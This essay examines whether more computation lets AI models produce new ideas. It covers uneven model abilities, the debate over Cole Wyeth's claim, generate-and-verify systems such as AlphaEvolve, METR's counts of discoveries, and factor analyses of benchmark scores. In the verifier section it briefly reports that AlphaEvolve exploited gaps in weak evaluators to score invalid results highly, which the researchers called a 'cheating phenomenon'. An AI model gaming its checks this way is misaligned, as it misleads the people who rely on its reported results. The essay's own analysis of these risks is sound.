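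Training also improves some skills more than others. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer, and less well in philosophy, creative writing and some of the sciences. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz that coding, which excites everyone at the moment, is not representative of everything AI does, because it is much easier to tell what is working in coding. Developers can improve one of a model's skills a great deal while doing little for the rest. People also practise some things more than others, but a student who practises mathematics for a year still talks, cooks and deals with other people.

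A third possible cause is that models' parameters are fixed after training, which Branwen compared to amnesia. A new employee who can't use the company's software learns it on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes how developers instead try to build such skills in beforehand, with the help of companies that make practice environments for using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He finds it odd that people expect human-like learners soon and are also enthusiastic about this work, which such learners would make pointless. Skills added this way will reflect what somebody thought worth paying for, and it is hard to see how anyone would build a practice environment for an idea that nobody has had yet.

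Mitchell puts more weight on the lack of a body and of desires. She argues that people seek out information and intervene in the world because they are curious and care what happens, while a language model learns by passively predicting the next token. In 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. These arguments might explain the mistake about the car. They are less convincing for pure mathematics, which needs no body, and "passive" is a poor description of reinforcement learning.

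Long-term memory is more obviously relevant to research. In July 2025, after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Willison (2025) quotes his list of likely obstacles to autonomous research, which includes long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Litt didn't claim to be sure of the list, and he thought some or all of these obstacles might soon disappear or might already have done so.

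These causes can operate together, and nobody has worked out how much of the unevenness each explains. Their relative contributions matter for the forecast because more computation could overcome some of them but not others. For example, longer runs and more agents might help with planning, but they leave the model's parameters fixed.

### Wyeth's claim and the replies to it

Most sceptics avoid saying exactly what models can't do, but Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of general intelligence, was bolder. In February 2025 he wrote that language models had "never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorems that anyone cared about, had written nothing that anyone would want to read a year later and, despite all they had memorised, had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science".

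Abram Demski, another AI theorist, asked for counterexamples. He had heard a rumour about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change to the setup, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it must be on the internet, but couldn't find it there. Demski thought models could plausibly have such insights, because learning to predict so much text might teach them things about the world that no single text contains.

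The replies to Demski contained several candidates, and each had a weakness:

- The immunologist Derya Unutmaz was greatly impressed by an idea for cancer treatment from OpenAI's o1-pro. But he was an enthusiastic early tester of OpenAI's products, and nobody in the discussion could point to an experiment that had confirmed the idea.
- Google's co-scientist produced five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria, one of which matched a result that a research team had not yet published. A sceptical reader then found that the team had apparently published a related finding and given it to the system.
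- Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, a case that had already interested mathematicians. A language model wrote millions of programs for this search, but people had built the rest of the system, and one reply called it a very untypical example of a model proving something.
- Robert Ghrist and two co-authors credited language models with an interesting conjecture and with a more elegant proof of it than their own. The authors had already proved the conjecture, however, and had picked the good proof out of many bad ones.

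The last example led one participant to object. Mathematicians often get ideas by trying half a dozen poor ones, rejecting most of them, and noticing something useful in what remains. If a model suggests the candidates and a person rejects most of them, it seems wrong to give the person all the credit. If we do so until models can manage the whole process alone, their originality will seem to appear suddenly, even though they will have been doing much of the work for years. Wyeth agreed that the example moved him a little, and said he would be convinced if mathematicians working this way began to outperform those working alone.

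Wyeth also named a test: proving any open mathematical conjecture that wasn't made up for the purpose. OpenAI's unit distance result of May 2026 passes it, since Erdős posed the problem in 1946 and Quanta Magazine calls it both simple to explain and mathematically deep. The model refuted the conjecture instead of proving it, but the difference is too minor to matter here. Scientific American reports that OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to verify the proof. They saw only an edited version of the model's output, which leaves some doubt about how the model found the proof but none about whether the conjecture is false. METR counts three more problems from well-known lists that people solved with AI in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. It calls these weak evidence that mathematics is speeding up, but a single case is enough to refute a claim of "never".

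So the claim of "no theorems that anyone cares about" is now false. The prediction about readers also looks wrong, because the number theorist Will Sawin soon improved on the model's construction, and he could hardly have done so without reading it. The statement about zero insights is harder to judge. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* argues that the model used ideas and strategies that mathematicians had already explored. Its contribution was to assume that Erdős was wrong and to keep applying known approaches until one worked. The article adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. On that reading, the result is at level 2, a new application of known tools, and it would still count as an insight if a person had produced it. But Wyeth had also told Demski's readers that his real standard was "conceptual knowledge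 production", and a defender of his view could say that this requires a new method or framework.

Wyeth had begun to change his mind before then. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in a proof about quantum computing, after several wrong attempts that Aaronson corrected. Wyeth thought this might be the last time he could reasonably defend his claim, and said that anything slightly more convincing would change his mind. He became less impressed with GPT-5's step when someone found a better trick that also settled a question Aaronson's paper had left open. By the end of the year he still saw no very convincing original insights from language models, but he admitted that he had underestimated reasoning models and said that, if he had to bet, he would bet that his claim would not hold up.

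Wyeth had already made a bet with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. Wyeth bet that this length would level off before it reached eight hours. He conceded in 2026, after METR published its score for Claude Opus 4.6, and wrote that his February 2025 predictions were probably wrong and that he now thought very short timelines to advanced AI were more likely than not. The concession was generous, because METR's tasks are mostly software work with a definite goal, and a model can complete a long one without producing a new idea.

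Demski was less settled than either side. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a longer debate, he admitted that his estimate of when superintelligence would arrive ranged from a few years to decades, depending heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. The main question in the debate was whether models can develop ideas themselves or only pick them up from people who already have them. A list of successes doesn't easily settle that, because someone can nearly always find a source for part of an idea.

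### People are uneven too

Noah Smith accepts that AI is jagged and denies that this makes it special. Chimpanzees have better working memories than people and do better at some strategic games, he writes in Noahpinion, and his rabbit can tell sounds apart far more sensitively than he can. We don't conclude that people lack real intelligence. "We are jagged general intelligences as well," as he puts it. (Some psychologists dispute the claim about chimpanzees' memory, because people who practise the same test do about as well, but the rabbit would be enough for his purpose.)

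Smith also mentions the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but like a fairly smart normal person when he talks about where to have lunch. Human abilities, too, are only loosely correlated. In the invented example above, where the correlation was 0.6, most people with an outstanding test score were not outstanding researchers.

All this rebuts the view that a foolish mistake about a car proves a machine unintelligent, but it doesn't rebut the statistical argument. To infer research ability from exam results, we need to know how the two are related in the population being tested. We know roughly how they are related in people, however uneven people's abilities are. But we can't learn how they are related in language models from the fact that rabbits hear better than we do.

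A related complaint is that jaggedness depends on the choice of standard, as with the navigation app and the driver. Karpathy's own definition uses the phrase "by human standards" twice. Mitchell reports that some scholars would drop the comparison with individual people altogether. They class language models with writing, libraries, markets and other technologies that give people access to what others have learned, which people don't measure with intelligence tests. One difficulty with comparing language models to libraries is that a language model, unlike a library, can refute a conjecture.

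Comparing AI with humans matters for science because the problems still open are mostly those that people have tried and failed to solve, or never had the patience to try. A system slightly better than people at everything would probably find nearly all of them hard, but one with different strengths and weaknesses should find some surprisingly easy. The unit distance problem may have been one of these, if solving it took a willingness to doubt Erdős and a great deal of tedious work. Jaggedness may therefore be a reason to expect some discoveries, but not to expect them across all of science.

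Smith takes this further and argues that AI can transform research while it remains weak elsewhere. His example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In the 1970s, mathematicians reduced the proof to a very large number of cases and had a computer check them. Although it couldn't hold a conversation or explain what a map was, the computer did an essential part of the proof that no person could have done.

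The mathematicians, however, supplied the idea. How much this matters depends on how the work divides up. Suppose a project has ten steps that take a month each, and an AI system does nine of them a hundred times faster but can't help with the tenth, which is deciding what to look for. The project now takes about 1.1 months instead of ten. That would be an enormous change to science, and Smith would be right to celebrate it. But nearly all the remaining time would go on the tenth step, so making the AI system faster at the other nine would hardly shorten the project further. The claim that AI is useful to science is thus weaker than the claim about scaling, which is that more computation will in time enable AI to do the tenth step too.

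Jaggedness may also prove temporary. The economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing." Sceptics can reply that developers close the valleys they know about and that, as Gans warned, we don't always know where the gaps are. This reply is reasonable, but it fits any result, because sceptics can always say afterwards that a task was close to the training data or too far from it, depending on whether AI succeeded. Their view is testable only if they predict failures in advance, and few of them have been as willing as Wyeth to put money on such a prediction.

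## The case that new ideas come where results can be checked cheaply

Some researchers agree with the proponents of scaling that models make real discoveries, and with the sceptics that models' abilities are uneven. They expect most of the discoveries in fields where a model can make thousands of attempts and a computer can easily pick out the ones that worked. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, Tao says the amount of automation people can use before the results turn into "slop" is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is".

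If this is right, whether more computation produces new ideas depends on the field, and in particular on how hard it is to find out that an idea is wrong.

### Generate, check, keep, repeat

A model generates many candidates, a verifier checks each one, and the system keeps or rewards the successes and starts again. Even a single round can achieve a lot. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem on any attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

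1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

The chance of at least one success is about 63% for 10,000 attempts and over 99% for 50,000. Without a verifier, the successes would be lost among thousands of wrong answers, which was the danger in Branwen's daydreaming loop.

Repeating the check after each change helps even more. Suppose a good solution takes 15 changes to a program, and the model has one chance in 100 of suggesting each right change. Getting all 15 right at once would take about 10^30 attempts. But if each right change raises the score, the system can keep it and look for the next one, so the whole search takes about 1,500 attempts.

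The saving depends on a score that rewards partial progress. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for ways to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. An arrangement could be scored by how many cylinders touch, but the search was faster and more successful when the score depended on the distances between them, so that moving two cylinders closer together counted as progress. A proof checker only accepts or rejects, so it gives no credit for a proof that is nearly right.

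### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. One of its first successes was in matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computer graphics and AI. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the standard method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

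AlphaEvolve doesn't ask a language model for a better method directly. It has the model improve a program that searches for one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the general cycle, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes what changed in the matrix program. Together they give these steps:

1. People write the instructions, a bare starting program and an evaluator, which is AlphaEvolve's verifier. The matrix program starts from a rough set of numbers and adjusts them little by little until they form a valid multiplication method.
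2. The system takes some programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model suggests changes to the code, for example to the way the program adjusts its numbers or measures its error.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
5. The system stores the best working programs, along with some that are unusual, so that the whole population doesn't descend from one early success. Then the next cycle begins.

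After 15 of these changes, the search program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) calls this the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication.

Other records were much smaller. According to R&D World, AlphaEvolve also improved the methods for 14 other matrix sizes and lowered the upper bound on a constant in an Erdős problem from about 0.380927 to 0.380924. That was the first progress on the bound since 2016, but it is hard to call it a new idea.

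Georgiev, Tao and colleagues later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. Tao values this breadth, saying in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians can now work on thousands of problems at once and "start doing statistical studies".

One of the 67 problems asks how few points of a p × p × p grid can contain a line in every direction, when the coordinates wrap around as hours do on a clock. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

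p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, or 53 of the 125 points when p is 5. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, but its authors had left a remainder of unspecified size. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves, a much more advanced subject. AlphaProof couldn't handle it, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* treats these as the only two options: a mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who will vouch for it.

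### Why the loop can go beyond human writing

Pre-training doesn't push a model past what people have written, and sometimes it penalizes a model for going further. Suppose a thousand documents from before 2025 all give 49 as the smallest known number of multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices. A model that gives "49" a probability of 1 has a loss of zero at that point. A model that had somehow found the better answer, and divided its probability equally between "48" and "49", would have a loss of about 0.7 each time, and training would push it back towards 49. AlphaEvolve's evaluator, by contrast, gives a working method with 48 multiplications a better score than one with 49, regardless of what people have written.

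A model trained only on text can recombine what it has read, but nothing in pre-training favours new combinations that work over those that don't. In IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason*, an interview after the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, Tao said that AI "really struggles" outside the literature and is guessing the next sentence. This was a reasonable description of imitation, but the discoveries of 2026 have made it outdated as an account of what models can do.

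AlphaEvolve stores its successes outside the model and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the parameters, so success on one problem may help the model with another. Researchers disagree about how far this training can extend what the pre-trained model could already do.

Human writing still matters in both cases, because the model learned from it how to suggest sensible changes. Georgiev and colleagues note that an ordinary search could test thousands or millions of small random alterations with the computation needed for one call to a language model. The model is worth using because it writes programs, and many elegant mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, while many useless ones do not. It can also write a search method that then tests millions of candidates by itself with little computation.

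Bigger models help with this kind of search, up to a point. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, needed millions of suggestions from small models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and does better with the best models available. On one easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that used both, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions were more varied.

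The loop also doesn't seem to depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its freely available system of the same type matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. However, matching a published result is easier than finding it, even without copying the solution.

An experiment by Georgiev and colleagues shows why. They asked AlphaEvolve for a set of points in a q × q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The set had to leave out as many points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large, but didn't tell it how. It immediately found much better sets and eventually reached that number. Just knowing that a result exists can therefore help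 a great deal, which makes the rumours that preceded OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes look more important.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that expert advice in the prompt "almost always" led to much better results. They conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach, but for which nobody had taken the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Most of its successes are therefore at level 2, which weakens the case that the loop produces new ideas in any stronger sense.

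Writing the verifier can also take a lot of human work. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but most of their problems already involved maximizing or minimizing a number. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes people who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions.

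A poorly designed verifier also gives high scores to invalid results. For example, if a function must never be negative, a program may check it at only a limited number of points. A search can then find a function that dips below zero between those points and still gets an excellent score. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps of this kind and called it a "cheating phenomenon".

### Tao's account of why mathematics came first

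In *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao (2026) explained why AI had disrupted mathematics so early. He had planned the talk more than a year before as "Machine Assisted Proof", but changed it significantly after the events of 2026. He said that for almost a century mathematicians had organised their profession around a scarcity of proofs, and that they now have an abundance of them.

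Tao named three features of mathematics that made this possible:

- Objective verifiability. Mathematicians may disagree about what is interesting, but they broadly agree on what counts as a correct and complete proof, and a computer can check one written in Lean.
- Digital form. Finding or checking a proof takes no laboratory, no measurements and no contact with the physical world.
- Plentiful data. A huge amount of good mathematical writing is available in digital form.

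Because of these features, he argued, the leading AI companies gave mathematics priority over other uses. His explanation therefore includes money and attention as well as the nature of the subject. If he is right, a field that lacks one or more of the three features could develop quite differently, which is a reason to doubt Patel's claim in *Grant Sanderson* that mathematics shows concretely what AI progress in other fields will look like.

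Tao described AI performance as "extremely jagged", both within mathematics and outside it. Models can now solve many open problems that people had thought difficult, often without special expertise from the user. They do far worse on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. Most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive computation.

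The unevenness of AI ability within mathematics fits the position well, since mathematicians have no checker for a good question or a useful definition. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting that spring roughly agreed that choosing concepts, understanding why a proof works and deciding which questions matter remained human work. In October, Tao said that solving problems used to be a good proxy for what mathematicians really wanted, but he now thinks that pursuing it blindly does active harm. The Indian Express reports that he compares open problems to lighthouses, because people learn from exploring the waters around them, including from failed attempts.

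Even proofs can be hard to check. The newspaper reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day, after a sign error in one undermined the other two. OpenAI had put 300 main results from the remaining 719 into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Checking is getting easier, though. It took about 20 years of human work to translate the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, into code that a computer could check. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into such code in 11 days.

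### METR's count of discoveries

If easy checking leads to discoveries, progress should be speeding up in fields where results are easy to check. METR looked for signs of this in August 2026. It collected every suitable data series it could find and looked for a change in slope, with January 2026 as a likely turning point. It counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster algorithm, no matter who made it. This avoids most arguments over credit, because the total should rise whether AI replaces researchers or helps them.

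The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. The table shows METR's figures for cURL (a widely used program for transferring data), OpenSSL (which encrypts internet traffic), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The ratios adjust for the incomplete year. METR gives the ratio for Microsoft, and the others use the same calculation.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
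| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times | 26 |

AI may have contributed to more of these flaws' discovery than the last column suggests, since people needn't mention the tools they used. Not all of the flaws are trivial. In cURL, reports above the lowest severity rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026, though only 3 of the 14 credit AI. METR generally found less acceleration among more serious flaws. The number of flaws known to have been exploited also grew more slowly in the first half of 2026, by 10%, compared with 45% for all reported flaws in one database. This may be because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

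METR found that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, but the acceleration is hard to measure. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but paper counts don't measure discoveries. Lists of famous problems are more selective, so they give very small numbers. Ben Green's list of 100 open problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. People have since solved two more and half of another. At the old rate, chance alone would produce three such results in eight months about one time in eight.

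The number of Erdős's problems solved rose in 2026, along with a surge in solutions credited to AI, but it had already risen in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for the earlier rise. The dates are also unreliable, because METR inferred them from the years of papers cited on a website whose owner, Thomas Bloom, warns against using it to date solutions.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven series on algorithms:

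- In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (nanoGPT), AI has made five credited contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the progress.
- In a similar contest to train an image classifier (CIFAR-10), an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusual for that contest.
- Nobody has improved the leading entry for the Hutter Prize, which rewards the best compression of a Wikipedia file, since October 2023.
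- Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, gained between 0.6% and 13.1% in speed with each yearly release from 2022 to 2025.
- Solutions to MIPLIB, a public library of such problems, improved most in late 2019 and early 2020.
- The chess program Stockfish has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with a single change, which made it 0.6% faster.
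- The matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how the work grows for very large matrices, fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990 and only to 2.3713 by 2024, always through human proofs.

METR used AI agents to collect and analyse all this data and warns that mistakes probably remain. It also saw only public discoveries.

### What the optimisation results mean for the position

A computer can time a program or compare the sizes of two compressed files, so these series ought to show the effect of easy checking most clearly. METR calls their flatness "somewhat of a puzzle". It is more puzzling because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January 2026 new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost.

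Some of the seven series are better evidence than others. Gurobi's last release in the data was in 2025, so that series can't show a change that began in 2026. The matrix exponent can't be checked as easily, since a new record needs a general proof. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't affect that record, because using its 48 multiplications repeatedly on larger and larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.79, far above the record low. But nanoGPT results are fast to check, and people have tried hard to improve them with AI. The researcher Jerry Tworek remarks on how little has come of all those tokens.

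METR offers four possible explanations for the difference between fields:

- People may have spent more on AI in some fields. Anthropic alone is giving away up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
- Some fields may be harder for language models, either because of the nature of the tasks or because developers trained the models less on them.
- Companies may keep some discoveries secret. Google DeepMind did announce that AlphaEvolve had sped up one part of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, but other gains may never become public.
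- The data may be better in some fields, and poor data can hide an acceleration.

Secrecy could explain a lack of public progress in training language models, especially since Anthropic has limited how much its Fable 5 model will help outsiders with that work. But it is a poor explanation for the lack of progress on Stockfish, because AI companies have little reason to hide improvements to a free chess program. Spending is a more plausible explanation for Stockfish, but it can't explain nanoGPT if Tworek is right about the tokens.

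The series also measure different things. Every new flaw adds one to a count, and old code that nobody has examined closely contains many flaws. A record changes only when someone beats the best result so far, which people have already spent years trying to improve. The same AI system could therefore raise the count steeply and barely affect the record, even with perfect verifiers for both. This would also explain why AlphaEvolve did so well across 67 mathematical problems, many of which had received less attention than chess programs.

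So easy checking can't fully explain where models make discoveries. The number of discoveries also depends on how much earlier searchers have left to find and how much people are willing to spend on looking. We also can't conclude from METR's figures that discoveries are rare where results are hard to check, because, as METR points out, problems where researchers can measure progress with a single number are generally easy to check. Physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge each other's work qualitatively, so a sudden improvement in their ideas might not appear in any data series.

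### Could other sciences have verifiers?

Johannes Kepler spent years trying odd relationships between the planets' orbits, some involving musical notes, and testing them against the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. Discussing Kepler with Tao on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says he thinks language models could do the same wherever such a bank of data exists. Most of the relationships would be nonsense, but a regularity that survived the test could lead to a deeper theory, as Kepler's laws helped lead to Newton's.

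Many sciences have large datasets, and scientists can add to them. Some work in any laboratory is already in a form that a computer can test. *CVEvolve* (2026), for example, applies automatic search to the programs that process scientific data. The falling cost of translating proofs into Lean suggests that AI can help build verifiers as well as use them.

But a data set is a good check on new ideas only if it can rule out coincidences. Before he found his laws of planetary motion, Kepler proposed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fit between the orbits of the six known planets. This theory matched the known distances fairly well, but it was wrong. A model that tries a million formulas on a small data set will find many that fit equally well. Testing them on new observations would eliminate most of them, but somebody has to make those observations.

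Agrawal, McHale and Oettl are more doubtful about automating science. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, assume that tasks with little data and a need for judgement will stay hard for AI. Their model treats scientific productivity as a product of four factors:

productivity = questions × ideas × test designs × tests

Each factor measures how productive scientists are at that stage, so a low value anywhere reduces the total. Taken literally, the formula implies that a tenfold improvement in ideas alone would make science ten times as productive. That seems too high when testing limits progress, since a laboratory that can run 50 experiments a year gains little from 5,000 ideas unless the model also helps choose the right ones. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao says this is already happening, as people can generate thousands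 of theories for a problem and now have to verify and evaluate them.

Patel qualifies his own hopeful answer in *Terence Tao*, the introduction to the same conversation. He notes that scientists have sometimes needed decades or longer to confirm a correct theory, and he doubts that anyone could turn the judgement that kept such theories alive into a reward for training.

Much shorter delays would also slow the loop. AlphaEvolve's matrix program needed 15 changes. If each one had required a three-month experiment before the next could begin, the search would have taken almost four years even if every experiment had succeeded, and more computers wouldn't have shortened it. A simulation could replace some of the experiments, but every simulation leaves something out, so a model that searched hard enough for a high score might find a drug that works only in the simulation.

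## Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

How easily results can be checked helps explain where models make discoveries, but not whether a model that gets better at mathematics will also get better at everything else. Originality may well rise with the scores if a single general ability lies behind them all, but it may not if models have many separate abilities. Psychologists have argued over the same question about people for more than a century, and since 2023 several teams have applied the psychologists' methods to AI models.

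### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Factor analysis, which grew out of this observation, starts from a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of tests, then finds the weighted sum of all the scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how much test-takers differ. This sum is the first dimension. The researcher then looks for a second dimension in the remaining variance, and so on, usually stopping when a new dimension captures no more variance than one would expect from random numbers.

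If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first dimension accounts for this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With 12 tests, the share is 8% if the tests are unrelated, 54% if they correlate at 0.5 and 100% if they correlate perfectly. (The formula belongs to the simplest version of the method, principal component analysis. Factor analysis in the strict sense sets aside whatever is peculiar to one test, including luck, and the share is then r itself.)

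### The general factor in people

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the first dimension accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Psychologists call this dimension the general factor, or g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that independently built sets of tests give versions of g that correlate at more than 0.95, and that g predicts how well people do in education and at work, and even their health.

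None of this shows that people have one general ability. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed a theory of how g could arise without one. If the mind had a thousand small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on a random half of them, any two tests would have about half of their abilities in common. Their scores would then correlate at about 0.5, much as real test scores do, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though no general ability existed. Krakauer therefore separates g as a pattern in the scores, which is well established, from g as a cause of the scores, which psychologists still dispute.

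### The same analysis on AI models

To apply the method to AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed scores from only 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 models, removed near-copies until 591 were left, and found one general factor across 12 tests.

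More studies followed in 2026. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July snapshot of a public leaderboard, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from that leaderboard's operator. Krakauer collected published scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) covered tests of how well models understand images and the physical world.

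| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* | 51 | 12 | 55% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The figure for Ilić and Gignac comes from Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different versions of the method. The number of factors also depends on the researcher's rule for when to stop adding them. Zhu mentions a study of 60 models and 44 tests that used a more lenient rule and found eight factors. But the general dimension is large in every row, and in most rows it is larger than in people.

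Correlated test scores do not show that models have more general intelligence than people do. If you tested pupils of every age in a school, spelling, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate, because older children are better at all three. Samples of models mix old and new in the same way. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, and warns that wide ranges of release dates raise such figures. Some tests cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

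Researchers can adjust for this by asking how much better or worse each model is than one would expect for its release date or size. The general dimension shrinks but does not disappear:

- Krakauer's share fell from 90% to 77% once he removed the trend over time.
- By a slightly different measure from the one in the table, Zhu's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was so small that the true change could be anything from a small rise to a drop of more than 30 points.
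- Kearns adjusted for the models' scale, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Whether to remove the trend over time from the scores depends on the question. Removing it is right if we want to know whether, of two models released in the same month, the one that is better at mathematics is also likely to be better at writing. But proponents of scaling want to know whether abilities rise together as models improve. The trend is their evidence, so removing it discards much of what they predicted.

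### What remains after the general dimension

Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index on the assumption that one dimension is enough. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first dimension captured about half the variance in the scores behind the index, and that every test counted towards it. The second dimension was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working through tasks on a computer but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

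*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) also finds that mathematics is somewhat separate from other subjects. In its analysis, most school and university subjects stay close to a general dimension, while mathematics and physics depart from it most clearly.

After Krakauer removed the general dimension from his five tests, 7 of the 10 correlations between them were negative. He takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation, but most of it follows from arithmetic. If a general dimension weights K tests almost equally, as his does, the remainders must add up to roughly zero for each model, and the average correlation between them must be close to −1/(K − 1). For five tests that is −0.25, and he found −0.24. It is more interesting that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

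Zhu tested how well a single number summarizes a model's ability. He hid one test at a time and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven. For four tests of paid work and similar tasks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three dimensions explained 81%. This four-point gain disappeared when he used a different prediction method. A single number therefore predicts most of the variation in scores, at least for tests that resemble those already in the table.

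Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, so raising it makes a model better at every task. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The scores would look nearly the same in both worlds, since performance on different tasks would improve together. Epoch AI sees the Claude dimension as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

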